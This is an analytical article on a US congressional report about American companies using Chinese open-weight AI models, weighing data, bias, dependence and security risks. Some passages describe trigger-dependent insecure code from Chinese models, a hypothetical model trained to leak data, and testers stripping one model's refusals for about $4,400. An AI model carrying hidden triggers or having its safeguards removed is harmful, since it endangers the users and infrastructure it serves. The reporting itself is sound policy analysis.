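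In their letter to DoorDash, the chairs acknowledged that companies may choose Chinese models for their "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization", according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). They add in their report that American developers offer no open-weight model that competes on price and performance. In the independent ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

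The report cites Chinese models' 41% share of downloads over the preceding year on the leading website for open models to show how widely they have spread. Sataua gives the same percentage from a Hugging Face study published in March, so the figure may have been eight months out of date. Automated software can also inflate download counts. The records from Airbnb and DoorDash are better evidence because they show what the companies did with the models, but three companies are too few to show how common the practice is.

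*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarizes the report's 12 recommendations. They include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, funding an American open-weight initiative, and creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Federal agencies could still apply for narrow waivers.

The bill of materials follows most directly from the company cases. Cursor's customers couldn't choose to avoid a Chinese model because they didn't know that Composer 2 contained one. Such a list would give them that choice without banning anything.

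### Which risks remain on American servers

The chairs and other critics describe several risks, and running an open-weight model on American servers affects each of them differently.

| Alleged risk | A Chinese company hosts the model | An American company hosts an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| User data reaches China | The host receives every prompt | Mostly removed |
| Hidden faults | Remain | Remain |
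| Political bias | Remains | Remains, but the user can retrain the model |
| Dependence | The host can raise prices or end access | The downloaded version keeps working, but newer ones may not be available |

#### Data sent to China

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) pointed out in their April letter to Airbnb that Chinese law requires companies to give public security authorities "technical support and assistance" on request. Chesky replied in May that lawmakers were "misunderstanding" the technology, saying that an open-source model has no access to data and that Airbnb gives none to Chinese companies.

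Chesky was largely right, and the committees now agree that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. A model's parameters are numbers in a file and can't send data anywhere by themselves. The risk is somewhat greater for an agent that can browse the web or run commands. If a developer had trained the model to leak information, the agent might do so even from an American server unless its operator restricted its connections.

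Chesky's defense doesn't apply to much of the traffic to Chinese models on OpenRouter. Vantage's estimates imply that DeepSeek's and Tencent's own servers processed about 10.8 trillion tokens on 27 November. The listed Chinese models averaged 23.7 trillion tokens a day that week. If the estimates are right, Chinese companies received a large part of the text those tokens represent, even if some of their servers were outside China.

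#### Hidden faults

The letter to Airbnb cites research by the security company CrowdStrike that linked security flaws in code written by DeepSeek to political triggers in the prompt. The November report also cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Running the model on a different server can't fix this, because the behavior comes from the model's parameters.

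The finding doesn't establish sabotage, because training a model to avoid certain subjects could also lead it to write unsafe code without anyone intending it to. The flaw is equally dangerous to a customer whether or not it was intended.

Lung reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued in May that the community around an open-source product would notice if something was wrong with it. This argument is more convincing for ordinary software, whose code programmers can read. Nobody can find a hidden fault by reading a model's billions of parameters, so researchers have to find the prompts that trigger it. Open weights make such tests easier, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. But that general claim doesn't show that any particular Chinese model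 is safe.

#### Political bias

The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warn in the foreword to their report that a company adopting a model also brings in its developers' priorities and assumptions. This risk, too, remains wherever the model runs. How much it matters depends on the task. A model's slant on Taiwan's status would be a serious problem in a school textbook, but it would rarely affect Airbnb's summary of a complaint about a broken shower.

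#### Dependence

The chairs compare Chinese models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American phone networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairs argue that models could be even harder to trace, since a company can adapt and rename them, as Anysphere did.

DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison with phone masts. The company said it might need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could move most of its other uses almost immediately. OpenRouter customers have also moved trillions of tokens between models within weeks. Replacing any one Chinese model is therefore usually easier than replacing a network of phone masts, but replacing all the Chinese models at once would be harder if no American model offered similar performance at a similar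 price.

A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer changes the terms for later versions, but access to those versions is less certain. Some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the chairs. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* recounts a July Reuters report that China was considering restrictions on advanced models, which could mean fewer open-weight releases.

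Prices could rise too. Z.ai lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million yuan, and DeepSeek raised the prices of its newest flagship models significantly in August. But if a developer has released a model's weights, customers can keep using it through other hosts, which limits how much the developer can charge.

#### Risks that don't depend on business use

Some of the report's most serious warnings have little to do with whether Airbnb or DoorDash uses a Chinese model. One concerns Z.ai's newest open-weight model, which an American developer found could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Testers reduced its refusal rate for harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. The proposed limits on contractors and infrastructure wouldn't stop attackers from downloading the model, even if every American company stopped using it.

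In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Bot Mutiny reports that in September, three US security agencies concluded that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale. Beijing has called such accusations "groundless". If the agencies are right, American developers have a legitimate complaint, but distillation doesn't by itself make a model dangerous to the companies that use it.

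The case for limits is therefore strongest where a hidden fault could do great damage, such as in software that helps run a power grid. It is much weaker for customer support on American servers, where the data risk is small and the company can check the results.

### Replies from companies and China

Quartz reports that when the committees' letter to DoorDash became public, a spokesperson said the company looked forward to discussing with them how it uses AI "safely and responsibly". Other American companies have defended open-weight models more directly. Microsoft (2026) published an open letter, also signed by Meta and Nvidia, arguing that such models let organizations control their own data and avoid being locked into a single provider. Microsoft rents out servers and Nvidia sells the chips in them, so both can earn money from open-weight models no matter who develops them.

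Snehal Antani, who heads the security company Horizon3.ai, takes the opposite view, telling Sataua that start-ups using cheap Chinese models risk exposing their code and user data to foreign surveillance. The warning is fair for models hosted by Chinese companies, but it applies much less to Airbnb's arrangement.

Chinese state media presented the investigation as an attempt to protect American dominance. In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese industry experts called the request politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Replacing a cheaper model with a more expensive one would raise costs, but the experts' suspicion about the lawmakers' motives doesn't address CrowdStrike's finding.

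### The ranking as a political argument

American writers have used OpenRouter's ranking both to warn about China and to argue against restrictions. *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* (The News) cites it alongside a warning from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that open models give China a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage". In *The AI 'death zone' is here*, the investor Minevich (2026) calls OpenRouter the closest thing the industry has to a television ratings service. Minevich concludes that a ban would be a tariff on America's own developers and that the United States should release better open models instead.

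OpenRouter's figures cover only its own customers, whereas a ratings service tries to measure a representative sample of viewers. The figures can show that American programmers choose Chinese models, which supports Minevich's point that a ban would burden them. They don't measure how much of the American economy depends on those models, and the ranking alone doesn't justify either side's policy.

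Chinese state media treat the ranking as a measure of the quality of the country's models. When Chinese models took the top five places in the week of 5–11 October, the state newspaper Global Times described OpenRouter's 172 trillion tokens as the amount processed by AI models worldwide. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the result an overall endorsement of the models' capabilities, stability and cost-effectiveness. OpenRouter warns that its ranking measures adoption, not quality.

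The article also exaggerates how quickly Chinese models caught up. Chu writes that they accounted for only 6% to 13% of use on OpenRouter in February. But the listed Chinese models processed 4.12 trillion tokens in the week of 9–15 February. If that were 13% of the total, OpenRouter would have processed about 32 trillion tokens that week, nearly twice as many as it did a month later. The percentages probably describe American companies' use, not the whole platform's.

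Global Times has also published a more careful view in its interview *Token calls exceed 140 trillion*, republished by the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Zheng Weimin, a member of the academy, welcomes the spread of Chinese models abroad but doubts that token counts are a good measure of success. Zheng prefers to count the agents active each day, since using more tokens doesn't necessarily produce better results, and compares judging success by token counts to a boss paying employees according to how many tokens they consume.
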